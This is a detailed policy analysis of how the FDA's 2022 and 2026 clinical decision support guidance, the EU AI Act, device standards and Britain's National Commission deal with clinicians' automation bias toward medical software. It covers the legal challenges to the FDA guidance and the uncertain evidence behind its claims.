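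Under its 2022 interpretation, the FDA also treated any risk score for a specific disease as a specific output. Software that told a doctor her patient had a 12% risk of heart disease would therefore fail criterion 3, while software that gave her a ranked list of treatments could pass. This is odd because the percentage leaves more of the decision to her than the list does, since she still has to work out what to do about the risk.

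Enzyme, a company that advises device developers, describes a problem with requiring lists. Cardiology guidelines recommend newer anticoagulants over warfarin for most patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but recommend warfarin for those with a prosthetic heart valve or moderate to severe narrowing of the mitral valve. A developer that followed the guidelines would have one recommendation for each group of patients. To stay exempt, it might have had to add a treatment that the guidelines advise against.

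### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced the guidance without first asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) compare the two versions in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. They report that Commissioner Marty Makary presented the change as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI, although the guidance barely refers to AI.

| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
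|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Discussed mainly under criterion 3 | Discussed under criterion 4 |
| A single recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score | Fails criterion 3 | The FDA won't enforce the rules for some scores |
| Urgent decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4, and criterion 3 as well in several examples |
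| Explaining the software | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, with detail suited to the user |

In the new text, the FDA removed the discussion of software automation, automation bias and time-critical decisions from the section on criterion 3, but it kept the definition of automation bias and the claim about urgency and placed them at the end of the section on criterion 4. It also still considers the level of automation and the urgency of a decision when judging whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. The law firm Sheppard Mullin misread the change and told clients that the FDA had removed the discussion. A developer who relied on the firm's summary could wrongly conclude that an urgent alert no longer needed FDA review.

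The FDA did drop one part of its 2022 discussion, the claim that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list. That was reasonable, because the evidence for the claim is weak. However, the agency still treats a specific output as failing criterion 3, and it has removed most of its explanation for why.

Cooley, another law firm, makes a smaller mistake in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), which says that software that gives a single recommendation can now be "non-device" CDS. Under the FDA's text, such software fails criterion 3 and remains a device, but the agency intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it doesn't plan to enforce the requirements that legally apply. The developer can sell the product either way. But as Gonzalez and Newberger point out, the FDA can withdraw its discretion if it decides it needs to, whereas it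 could not as easily impose those requirements on software that was never a device.

The FDA corrected the document on 29 January. An analysis in the National Law Review had reported that the section on criterion 3 still excluded time-critical software in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. The corrected version deletes that wording from two pages, but several later examples still describe urgent software as failing both criteria 3 and 4. This makes no practical difference, because software that fails criterion 4 is a device whether or not it meets criterion 3.

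#### When only one option is appropriate

The FDA's condition for enforcement discretion, that a recommendation be the only clinically appropriate option, is hard to apply. The National Law Review notes that the FDA does not explain how it will judge this. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. In many infections a doctor could reasonably choose among several drugs, so either the example fails the condition or the condition is looser than it sounds. Another example allows a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". This is more precise, but the software itself has to assess how probable they are.

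A deeper problem is that the condition assumes the software is right. Suppose it recommends a newer anticoagulant for a woman with atrial fibrillation because her record does not mention her prosthetic heart valve. The drug is the only appropriate option given the information in the record, but it is wrong for her. Automation bias does harm in cases like this, because a doctor who has little reason to doubt the recommendation may never ask about the valve.

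Criterion 4 offers some protection, because the FDA recommends that software show the clinician relevant unknowns, including missing data. If software displayed "no information on heart valves" beside its recommendation, the doctor would know what to check. Such a notice is closer than a general warning to the designs that worked in experiments, which let people see at a glance why the advice was wrong.

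#### What the clinician has to be able to review

Two of the FDA's examples show what criterion 4 requires. Both describe software that ranks approved treatments by searching a database of clinical studies, and neither involves an urgent decision. One ranks cancer drugs and can be exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports, a summary of how strong each study is, and the studies that best match the patient. The other ranks treatments for depression, but it doesn't supply the full reports or identify the best-matching studies, so it is a device.

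These products differ only in design and disclosure. In that sense the FDA already has a rule about design, although developers can avoid it by accepting device status. A third example shows that good performance data alone are not enough. Software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites recommends what to do after a mammogram, using the radiologist's written findings. It fails criterion 4 because the doctor can't tell which information it considered or which factors influenced its advice.

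In its 2026 guidance on clinical decision support software, the FDA asks for less technical detail than it did in 2022. It now wants developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and avoid overloading the clinician. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes a much stronger emphasis on usability. Companies with complex or secret algorithms benefit from the change, and clinicians probably do too, because a busy doctor is more likely to read two lines about her patient than ten pages about how the developer trained a model.

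Neither version requires evidence that clinicians use the information. The FDA defines the problem as over-reliance, but it checks whether clinicians could avoid over-relying on the software, rather than whether they do. It says only that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to determine whether their software meets criterion 4. A developer could therefore supply every study report and still qualify for exemption, even if its own records showed that clinicians almost never opened them.

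### Two heart-risk calculators

One of the FDA's examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from her weight, smoking history, blood pressure and BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. In 2022 the software would have been a device subject to full regulation because it produces a risk score. In 2026 it is still a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules against it.

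Suppose the developer changes only the output, so that the same inputs produce the risk of an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA still regulates this version. A doctor can compare a long-term risk with a guideline, ask about family history and measure the blood pressure again at the next visit, but with a 24-hour risk she may have to decide at once whether to admit the patient. The FDA considers her unlikely to have time to review the basis for the prediction, so the software fails criterion 4. This also makes it ineligible for enforcement discretion, which is available only to software that meets the other criteria.

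The FDA would regulate even the long-term version, rather than exercise enforcement discretion, if the developer added genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction. A doctor can judge whether a smoking history supports a high score, but she has no accepted knowledge for judging whether such a variant does.

Gonzalez and Newberger object that the FDA does not say how far beyond 24 hours a prediction must look before the agency tolerates it. The FDA's other examples narrow the range slightly. The agency extends discretion to software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. It treats software that predicts a hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings as time-critical, but does not state how far ahead the prediction looks. A developer whose software predicts 30 days ahead would have to guess how the FDA would treat it or ask the agency.

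How far ahead a tool predicts is also only a rough guide to how much time the doctor has. A family doctor may have ten minutes to discuss a ten-year risk, while a hospital team may have several hours to consider a 24-hour one. The line makes more sense as a judgement about harm. A wrong long-term score can do damage, but there is a chance to notice the error at later appointments, whereas a patient wrongly sent home with a low 24-hour risk may die that night. The 2019 draft's risk framework would have addressed this difference in harm more directly than a theory about automation bias does.

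### The source for the claim about urgency

The FDA supports its account of automation bias with one citation, a six-page 2004 paper by M. L. Cummings, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*. Cummings presented it at a conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The paper covers the effects of automation bias on decision-support systems, particularly in aviation. Cummings argues against high levels of automation in time-critical settings with many changing constraints, such as air traffic control and military command, because no decision aid there can be perfectly reliable.

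The paper adequately supports the general concept. Cummings describes people's tendency to disregard contradictory information, or not to look for it, once a computer has offered a solution. The FDA's claim about urgency is stronger than the paper's. Cummings wrote that time-critical settings can make the bias worse, while the FDA states without qualification that automation bias "increases" in situations that require urgent action.

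*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, a later study by Boussemart, Donmez, Cummings and colleagues, had as its main hypothesis that people under time pressure rely more on automation to cope with the extra work. This suggests that the point still needed testing. Participants planned missile strikes by matching missiles to missions. Experiments on time pressure have still produced conflicting results.

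The 2004 paper the FDA cites concerns pilots, controllers and military operators, so it offers no direct evidence about clinicians. Cooley criticises the FDA for still relying on a single article from before smartphones became common. The paper's age matters less than Cooley implies, because people's attention has not obviously improved since 2004, and later experiments have found automation bias in radiologists and medical students. The FDA could have cited several of these experiments. Because it did not, its claim that the bias exists looks less well supported than it is, and readers cannot see from the guidance how uncertain the claim about urgency is.

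The FDA doesn't need that claim to reach its conclusion about urgent software. Criterion 4 requires that the clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently. If she has 30 seconds and the review takes five minutes, she can't do it, whether or not time pressure makes people more trusting of machines. Basing the argument on the time available would be simpler and harder to dispute. It would also allow for urgent software whose recommendations a clinician can check in seconds, such as a warning that displays the one abnormal test result behind it. Cooley's other complaint, that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, would then carry less weight, because the FDA would be judging software by how long the check takes.

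### Objections to the 2022 guidance

The main challenge came from the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, which petitioned the FDA on 6 February 2023 to withdraw the guidance. Fox, in *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance*, describes its members as software developers, patient groups, clinical societies, health care providers and payers. The Coalition had lobbied Congress for the exemption, so it had a strong interest in a broad reading of it. Most of its arguments were about law, but some depended on the evidence about automation bias.

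#### Whether the statute allows it

The Coalition argued that the FDA had replaced the words of the Cures Act with its own. As Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance* explains, the Act does not require exempt software to offer more than one recommendation and does not mention urgent decisions. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* raised a similar concern that the FDA might be adding hurdles to criterion 2 that are not in the statute.

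The objection is strong for criterion 3. The best reply is that software "supports" a professional only if it leaves the decision to her, and software that people follow without thinking does not. But that reading would make a product's legal status depend on how its users behave, while Congress wrote about what the developer intends. The FDA has a stronger case on criterion 4, because the Act itself requires that the professional not rely "primarily" on the software. In deciding whether a product meets that requirement, the agency can reasonably consider what makes people rely on software too much.

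The 2026 revision therefore improved the FDA's legal position by moving automation bias to criterion 4. That position matters more than it did in 2022 because, since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The FDA would have to persuade a court that its interpretation is the best one. The rule against specific outputs remains under criterion 3, where it is still vulnerable to legal challenge, although enforcement discretion leaves fewer companies with a reason to sue.

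The Coalition also accused the FDA of an "end run" around the process Congress had provided for extending its oversight. It apparently meant the process for bringing exempt software back under regulation by a final order, which requires the government to find a likelihood of serious harm and take comments first. The FDA can answer that it was only interpreting the exemption, and that software that never met the criteria needs no such order. Whether that answer succeeds depends on how the dispute about criterion 3 is resolved.

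#### Whether the public had a chance to comment

The FDA added automation bias to its guidance between the draft and the final version, so nobody had been able to comment on it. The Coalition argued that this violated federal law, and that a final document should be a logical outgrowth of the draft. The FDA's defence is that its guidance is not binding, since it contains recommendations and developers may use other approaches to satisfy criterion 4. Agencies generally do not have to follow the full rulemaking procedure when they issue guidance.

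That defence understates how much guidance matters in practice, because few companies will risk an enforcement action to test a disagreement with their regulator. On policy grounds, the Coalition was right, since commenters could have pointed out the weak evidence on lists and the thin support for the claim about urgency. The same criticism applies to the 2026 version, which the FDA also issued without prior comment, though industry mostly welcomed it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) page invites comments at any time, but the agency had already made its decision.

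#### Whether the FDA is regulating doctors

US states license doctors and regulate medical practice, while the FDA regulates products. *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports the Coalition's view that if software is transparent enough for users to reach their own conclusions, any error they make is a matter for the state medical boards rather than the FDA.

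This argument assumes that a doctor who can check the software is responsible for every failure to do so. The experiments make that hard to accept. In the maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people followed wrong advice less often when the display showed the same route more clearly. A product's design can therefore cause predictable errors across thousands of users. A medical board can discipline a doctor for accepting a bad recommendation, but it can't make the company change a misleading display.

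The Coalition's argument is stronger against a rule aimed at carelessness in general. A doctor can also rely too much on a textbook or a senior colleague, and nobody expects the FDA to prevent that. The agency's case is strongest where the developer controls the cause of the over-reliance, for example by hiding the inputs or pre-selecting a dose.

A related problem is that hospitals often write or adjust the alerts themselves. The Electronic Health Record Association told the FDA in December 2022 that developers may have little or no control over how a hospital configures these tools, and that it was unclear who would be responsible for complying. In its *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024), the Senate HELP Committee asked how the agency had considered small providers, and whether a tool that counted as a device would be subject to all the device rules, including fees. A small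 clinic that writes one useful alert could hardly go through the 510(k) process, and might delete the alert instead.

#### Whether there is a problem to solve

The Coalition argued that the FDA's own records showed no public health problem. According to Medmarc's *FDA Encountering Strong Opposition to CDS Final Guidance*, the petition noted that the agency had examined the risks three times. Its 2020 report had identified four adverse events, and its 2022 report had identified no others.

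Incident reports mostly can't detect automation bias, so a count of four events is weak evidence that the software is safe. The duty to report applies to devices, which makes harm from exempt software even less likely to appear. But the low count doesn't support the FDA's rule either, and the agency did not present other data on how often CDS software misleads clinicians.

The petition also said that the guidance would discourage innovation and overwhelm the FDA with applications. Some developers disagreed about innovation. MedTech Dive reported that Bayesian Health, which makes software to detect sepsis, and Mayo Clinic, which was developing algorithms to find heart conditions, considered the clarity helpful. Both work on products that are likely to be devices under any version of the guidance, so a clear rule would add little burden for them, but it could add more for developers of simple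 risk scores.

#### Free speech

Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, filed a second petition in July 2023. She argued that the guidance violates the First Amendment by suppressing information that software would otherwise give doctors. In her view, this also limits what doctors can tell their patients. She also argued that people who want the information could challenge the guidance in court. BioWorld's *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal* reports that she asked for an investigation led by the FDA commissioner's office.

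The FDA can reply that it regulates product safety and does not ban opinions. A company may publish the same recommendation in a journal, and it may sell the software once the product meets the device requirements. But the 2022 rule treated software differently depending on the advice it displayed, because software could be exempt if it ranked three treatments but not if it recommended only one. If a court considered that a restriction on speech, it would expect the government to show that the distinction prevents real harm. A 2004 conference paper on aviation would be poor evidence of that. Enforcement discretion has weakened Evans's practical complaint but not her constitutional one, because single recommendations remain legally subject to the device rules.

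#### The opposite complaint

Since January 2026, the FDA has also faced some criticism for being too lenient. Gonzalez and Newberger, who think the agency has often been too cautious about low-risk software, question whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They point out that software that gives doctors risk scores or likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated it. Under enforcement discretion, a developer can sell such software without first showing the FDA that its predictions are accurate or that clinicians notice its errors.

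### Whether the FDA answered

The FDA's 180-day period for giving the Coalition an initial response ended on 5 August 2023 without a resolution. Bradley Merrill Thompson, the lawyer who filed the petition, examined how long the agency usually takes in JD Supra's *Unpacking Averages* and wrote that he "may well die" before hearing back.

In December 2024 the FDA restated its position in answers to frequently asked questions. Exempt software still had to offer options instead of a single recommendation, and software for time-critical decisions was still a device. The agency made exceptions for simple calculations that doctors could do by hand and for tools that only retrieve a patient's results or history. When Medmarc described this document, the FDA had not replied to either petition.

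The January 2026 guidance then gave the Coalition part of what its petition had requested, which was that the FDA let exempt software recommend a single diagnosis or treatment and stop treating urgency as an automatic bar to exemption. Developers can now offer a single recommendation in practice if it is the only appropriate one, though the FDA has not conceded that the law entitles them to do so. The agency did not change its position on urgency, so a company that sells a sepsis alarm must still comply with the device rules, as it had to in 2022.

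## How European, British and international regulators treat automation bias

The FDA uses automation bias to decide which software to regulate, whereas the European Union's AI Act mentions the bias when setting out a duty for companies whose systems it already treats as high-risk. British device law does not mention automation bias, but an expert commission recommended reforms in September 2026 that would affect how manufacturers and hospitals deal with it. International device standards cover it indirectly by requiring manufacturers to anticipate users' likely mistakes.

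### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a hospital buys software that helps nurses decide which patients to see first, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for decisions that people make. The provider can build safeguards into the product or tell the deployer which ones to put in place. The company in the example could withhold its rating until the nurse has entered her own, or it could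 instruct the hospital to teach nurses about over-reliance. The Act does not specify which to choose and requires only that the measures be appropriate and proportionate.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system in use. This article doesn't mention automation bias.

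As adopted in 2024, the Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under EU product-safety laws such as the Medical Device Regulation. A system also qualifies if it has a use that the Act lists as sensitive, for example in education, asylum or criminal proceedings. The European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk. As Laux and Ruschemeier point out, a system is not high-risk merely because its design encourages over-reliance.

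These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, had moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A provider can exempt a system with a listed use from the duties if it judges that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. No authority checks this judgement before the product goes on sale. A company might say that its software only comments on grades that examiners have already given, when in practice the examiners change their grades to match its comments. Laux and Ruschemeier call this a gap in protection, because Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. A company that underestimates automation bias is therefore more likely to conclude that it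 has no duty to address it. The exemption does not apply to medical devices.

### Why the Act names this bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 already included the reference, with little explanation. In an opinion, the European Parliament warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, mentioned experiments that had shown the consequences, and called for safety by design as well as training. Lawmakers left this passage out of the final Act's introductory text.

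Because the Act singles out automation bias, Laux and Ruschemeier infer that lawmakers gave priority to human autonomy. A person who wrongly rejects the software's advice has at least made the decision herself. Another, simpler explanation is that the Act relies on human oversight as a safeguard, and automation bias is the most obvious way for that safeguard to fail.

### Who can reduce the bias

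The Act gives only the provider an explicit duty to address automation bias, although deployers control many of its causes, including workload and training. If a hospital doubles the number of scans each radiologist must read in an hour, the provider cannot make up for the lost time by improving the software's display.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read Article 26 together with Article 14, so that deployers must also raise awareness of automation bias as far as they control its causes. This is persuasive for training, since proper training in overseeing a system includes learning how oversight commonly fails. It is less certain for workload, because a hospital could reply that the Act requires awareness, and that a lighter workload makes people more careful without making them more aware of the bias.

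That reply reveals a weakness in the Act's wording, because some effective measures do not work through awareness. For example, ScreenTrustCAD prevented over-reliance in the first readings by hiding the AI's results. Warnings do work through awareness, but those that Vicente and Matute tested did not remove all the extra errors. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the Act's focus on awareness unnecessarily limits the range of remedies.

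Awareness measures could draw on efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in US courts. Researchers there have suggested building reminders of human fallibility into the software that decision-makers use, slowing the pace of decisions, simplifying tasks and keeping records that could reveal a pattern of bias. The comparison has limits, because psychologists explain automation bias mainly by attention rather than social prejudice. If attention is the problem, slower decisions and simpler tasks should still help, but reminders may not, because they add to the reading of people who already have too much to read.

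### Proving a breach

A provider that breaches Article 14 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But an inspector can't observe whether people are aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, because the Act requires oversight to be effective, the occurrence of automation bias could be evidence that the provider or deployer failed to make people sufficiently aware of it.

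Someone would then have to prove that the bias occurred. Suppose a recruiter rejects a well-qualified applicant after the software gives him a low score. She may have deferred to the score, or she may have formed the same opinion from his application. To tell which happened, an investigator would need many of her decisions, preferably including some made on similar applications without the software. Laux and Ruschemeier think that recreating the conditions later in an experiment would usually cost too much.

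A standard test of susceptibility to automation bias would be cheaper, but none exists, and they doubt that a court would give it much weight. They compare it with the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to look for unconscious prejudice but which may not predict behaviour well. Another problem with testing individuals is that over-reliance also depends on the display, as the maze experiments showed, so the same recruiter could do well with one product and badly with another.

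Expert testimony is the most practical remaining option. A psychologist could review what the provider told staff, how the deployer organised their work, and the system's logs. The Court of Justice of the European Union relies heavily on evidence from the parties, and in earlier cases with uncertain science it has considered experts' credentials and whether they worked for public or private institutions. A case about automation bias could therefore depend on which side finds the more credible expert.

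Some decisions have no correct answer to check them against. If a judge follows an AI system's recommendation, only another legal procedure, such as an appeal, can establish that her ruling was wrong.

### Standards and current research

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission requested standards under the Act in May 2023. When Laux and Ruschemeier wrote in 2025, no standard yet existed for how providers should make people aware of automation bias.

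They propose that the standards refer to the current state of research, so that providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep their knowledge up to date. They think the best measure might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect little support for imposing that cost on every high-risk system. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

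A rule that refers generally to research can adapt as the evidence changes, but it leaves companies to decide which findings count. One company could cite the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues to justify making users answer before they see the advice, while another could cite work suggesting that this sometimes makes automation bias worse. A checklist is easier to follow and to inspect, but it can preserve a weak finding for years. For example, the FDA's 2022 claim that lists are safer than single recommendations would have seemed reasonable to include.

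Until there is a standard, the most detailed official discussion of oversight in the EU is probably *Human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a TechDispatch paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. The paper identifies 12 mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that automation does not influence human judgement, that people and machines always work better together, and that the person in charge has the authority and means to override the system. It does not offer a legal interpretation.

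In the paper, oversight is "effective" if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. This test compares a person using the system with the system working alone, rather than with a person working unaided. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 cases, people corrected 30 of the system's 100 errors but introduced 45 of their own. Their oversight was therefore harmful on average, even though they did better with the system than without it.

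TechDispatch recommends measures mostly for the organisation using the system, including enough time for each review, fair working conditions, training, audits and checks on samples of decisions. For the software, it recommends a clear interface and explanations, although it also lists the belief that explanations improve oversight as a mistaken assumption. The two positions are compatible if explanations help only when people can check them, as the maze experiments suggest.

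### When a human decision counts as automated

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which predates the AI Act, contains a stricter rule. Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. Organisations have often assumed that they comply if a human makes the final decision.

The Court of Justice weakened that assumption in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment, a decision can count as automated if it depends decisively on the software's output, even if the person responsible could have decided otherwise. A bank could therefore satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, with fully informed and well-trained loan officers, and still breach the GDPR because the officers nearly always follow the score.

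Unlike the AI Act's awareness duty, this makes it legally important how much officers actually rely on the score. But frequent agreement with the score would not prove that officers defer to it, so the bank would need to have them assess a random sample of applications without seeing it.

### Device rules and foreseeable mistakes

European device law dealt with users' mistakes long before the AI Act. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use error as far as possible, taking into account users' knowledge, training and working environment. It requires them first to make the design as safe as they can, then to add protective measures such as alarms, and only then to rely on warnings and training. Article 9 of the AI Act sets a similar order for high-risk systems. A manufacturer that could reduce over-reliance by changing the screen therefore can't rely only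 on a warning in the manual, even though Article 14 refers to awareness.

Manufacturers commonly use two international standards to show that they meet these requirements. The first, ISO 14971, sets out how to manage risk. The manufacturer identifies what could go wrong, including misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour, estimates how likely and how serious the harm is, reduces the risk, and keeps checking its estimates after the product goes on sale.

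Automation bias fits easily into this procedure. Suppose mammography software wrongly rates 10 of every 100 cancers as normal, and radiologists accept three of those ten ratings when they would have found the cancer alone. The software then causes three missed cancers in every 100:

$$0.10\times 0.30=0.03$$

The manufacturer could halve this harm by halving either how often the software is wrong or how often radiologists accept its mistakes. It cannot estimate the harm without knowing both. Read carefully, ISO 14971 therefore already calls for evidence about automation bias. But the standard doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, so the manufacturer has to set that limit and justify it.

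The second standard, IEC 62366-1, covers usability. It defines a use error as an action, or a lack of action, that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. This definition includes both commission and omission errors. The manufacturer must describe the situations in which a use error could cause harm, improve the interface through repeated testing, and test the finished version with representative users.

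Two details of IEC 62366-1 make it easier to overlook automation bias. A malfunction that causes an unexpected result does not count as a use error, so a manufacturer may record a wrong diagnosis as a software fault and never ask why the doctor accepted it. The standard also distinguishes use error from abnormal use, which is deliberate conduct that the manufacturer could not reasonably control through the interface. A manufacturer might classify skipping a required check as abnormal use. This would be hard to defend if most doctors skip the check when busy, because the behaviour would be predictable and a different design might change it.

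In January 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published ten principles for developing devices that use machine learning. One is to assess the performance of the human and the AI together in the setting where the device will be used. The principles aren't binding. A manufacturer could follow that principle and still miss automation bias if it reported only overall accuracy.

Manufacturers of products covered by both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act can combine their evidence for both laws in one technical file, but it is not always clear which products those are. According to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe told the European Commission that its planned guidelines on high-risk classification could create legal uncertainty for devices that combine AI with fixed rules. For example, a prescribing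 system might use a fixed rule to warn about drug interactions and AI to suggest doses. Doctors can over-rely on either, as the medical students did with simple alerts, but the AI Act applies only to AI.

### Britain's National Commission

In September 2025, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. A year later the commission published *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026). Its central conclusion is that regulators should rely less on a single approval before sale, because AI products change quickly and perform differently in different hospitals.

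The National Commission asked for evidence between December 2025 and February 2026 and received 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that 61% considered the clinical evidence requirements insufficient and 65% wanted more monitoring of products after sale. According to the charity Patient Safety Learning, health professionals also said that a lack of training in AI increases the risk of automation bias. These are the opinions of people who chose to respond. They show that professionals recognise the problem but are weak evidence that training would solve it.

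Respondents also wanted clinicians to keep oversight of AI, as did 78 members of the public who took part in workshops for the Health Foundation, a research charity. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes human oversight as a critical condition of the workshop participants' support. If patients accept AI because a doctor will check it, regulators have a strong reason to find out how well doctors check it.

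#### Human factors and information for users

The recommendation closest to a rule about design is that the MHRA should give manufacturers guidance on human factors. HSSIB, the safety investigator, welcomed it because the guidance would cover development, design and testing. If the MHRA asked manufacturers to run tests with wrong outputs, those tests would reveal commission errors. Guidance limited to readable screens and clear buttons would add little to IEC 62366-1.

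The National Commission also emphasises better information for users. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) says that manufacturers may have to provide model cards and dynamic labelling, which they can update as their products change. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the National Commission's technology working group, said that being honest about a system's uncertainties would help clinicians judge when to question its output. But model cards have had mixed results in experiments. Doctors can use a label such as "less accurate in patients with metal implants" to decide which results to doubt, which they can't do with an overall accuracy figure.

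#### Staged authorisation

The National Commission recommends that new AI models start with a limited authorisation, which the MHRA compares to British learner drivers' L-plates. Hospitals would use a model under close supervision, and the manufacturer would receive fuller authorisation once it had shown that the model was safe and worked well. HTN reports that these could be hospitals that can show they are ready for AI, with extra risk controls.

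A supervised hospital trial is a good opportunity to measure automation bias, because the hospitals would already be collecting data. They could also hide the model's output in a random sample of cases to see how clinicians perform without it. But a small trial would give only a rough estimate. If the model is wrong in 2% of cases, a trial of 2,000 cases would contain about 40 wrong outputs. If clinicians followed eight of them, the true rate at which they follow wrong outputs could plausibly be between about 10% and 35%.

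The supervised stage could also make the model look safer than it is. Clinicians who know that a product is new and that they are being watched will probably check its advice carefully, and hospitals that are well prepared for AI may have more time and better training than others. The same clinicians may check less after a year of mostly correct advice in an ordinary hospital, so the MHRA would need to measure their reliance again after full authorisation.

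#### Monitoring and responsibility

Continuous monitoring could detect this change, but only if it covers clinicians as well as software. Suppose a product is wrong in 20 of every 1,000 cases. At first clinicians catch half of the errors, so ten get through. Two years later they catch a quarter, so 15 get through. Errors affecting patients have risen by half, but the software's reported accuracy would be 98% both times. The National Commission recommends more regular performance reports from manufacturers and better incident reporting, but neither would necessarily reveal the change. Many clinicians do not know that the Yellow Card scheme, Britain's system for reporting harm from medicines and devices, already covers AI devices, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*.

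The National Commission spreads responsibility more widely than Article 14 does. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* lists recommendations that contracts specify which risk controls the manufacturer and the healthcare provider must deliver, that providers train their staff to use AI, and that health departments publish guidance on what makes an organisation ready for it. Sharing responsibility in this way matches the causes of automation bias better than a duty on software companies alone. If a product is safe only when a radiologist has at least a minute for each scan, the contract could require the hospital to provide that time.

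According to HTN, the National Commission wants clearer contracts partly so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight" of responsibility after a product is in use. TechDispatch raises the same concern, citing the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator absorbs the blame to protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A doctor who has two seconds to approve a recommendation is in this position if her hospital later treats her approval as proof that the decision was hers.

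#### What the government has accepted

The MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026), published on 6 October, says that the government has accepted the recommendations. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that the government accepted all 44, but that this changes no law immediately. The response sets ten priorities for the next year, including stronger monitoring after sale, risk controls for real-world use and staff training. None of the priorities' headings mentions over-reliance or human factors, so work on automation bias will depend on how the MHRA carries out these broader tasks.

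Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that the UK government has committed to reforming the law on AI devices. The MHRA has opened a third round of AI Airlock, a scheme in which companies test products under its supervision. Arnold & Porter describe a health bill that would let ministers create a licensing system for devices. The MHRA could then assess AI products itself instead of relying on the private bodies that now review them.

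Many products currently get no independent review. HTN reports that the National Commission found that manufacturers place many AI products in Class I, the lowest risk class, by their own declaration. According to *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, from the trade association techUK, the Commission thinks some of these products need more scrutiny before use, but it also wants clearer rules on which low-risk decision-support tools are not devices. Regulators can't judge a tool's risk from the software alone, because a tool that makes minor suggestions is low-risk only if its users would notice a seriously wrong one.

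### Voice tools that draft medical notes

According to HTN, MHRA guidance confirms that some ambient voice tools are medical devices, while others are not if their only purpose is to transcribe or summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. The guidance advises users of the unregulated tools to consider carefully what information and practices they need to use them safely.

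The exemption relies on the clinician's review, and automation bias is a reason to doubt that the review will always catch mistakes. Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the software's draft leaves it out. The doctor has to notice the omission in a fluent page of text, with nothing to prompt her. If she signs the draft, another doctor may later rely on it and prescribe penicillin, so the software's mistake can affect treatment even though it never recommended one.

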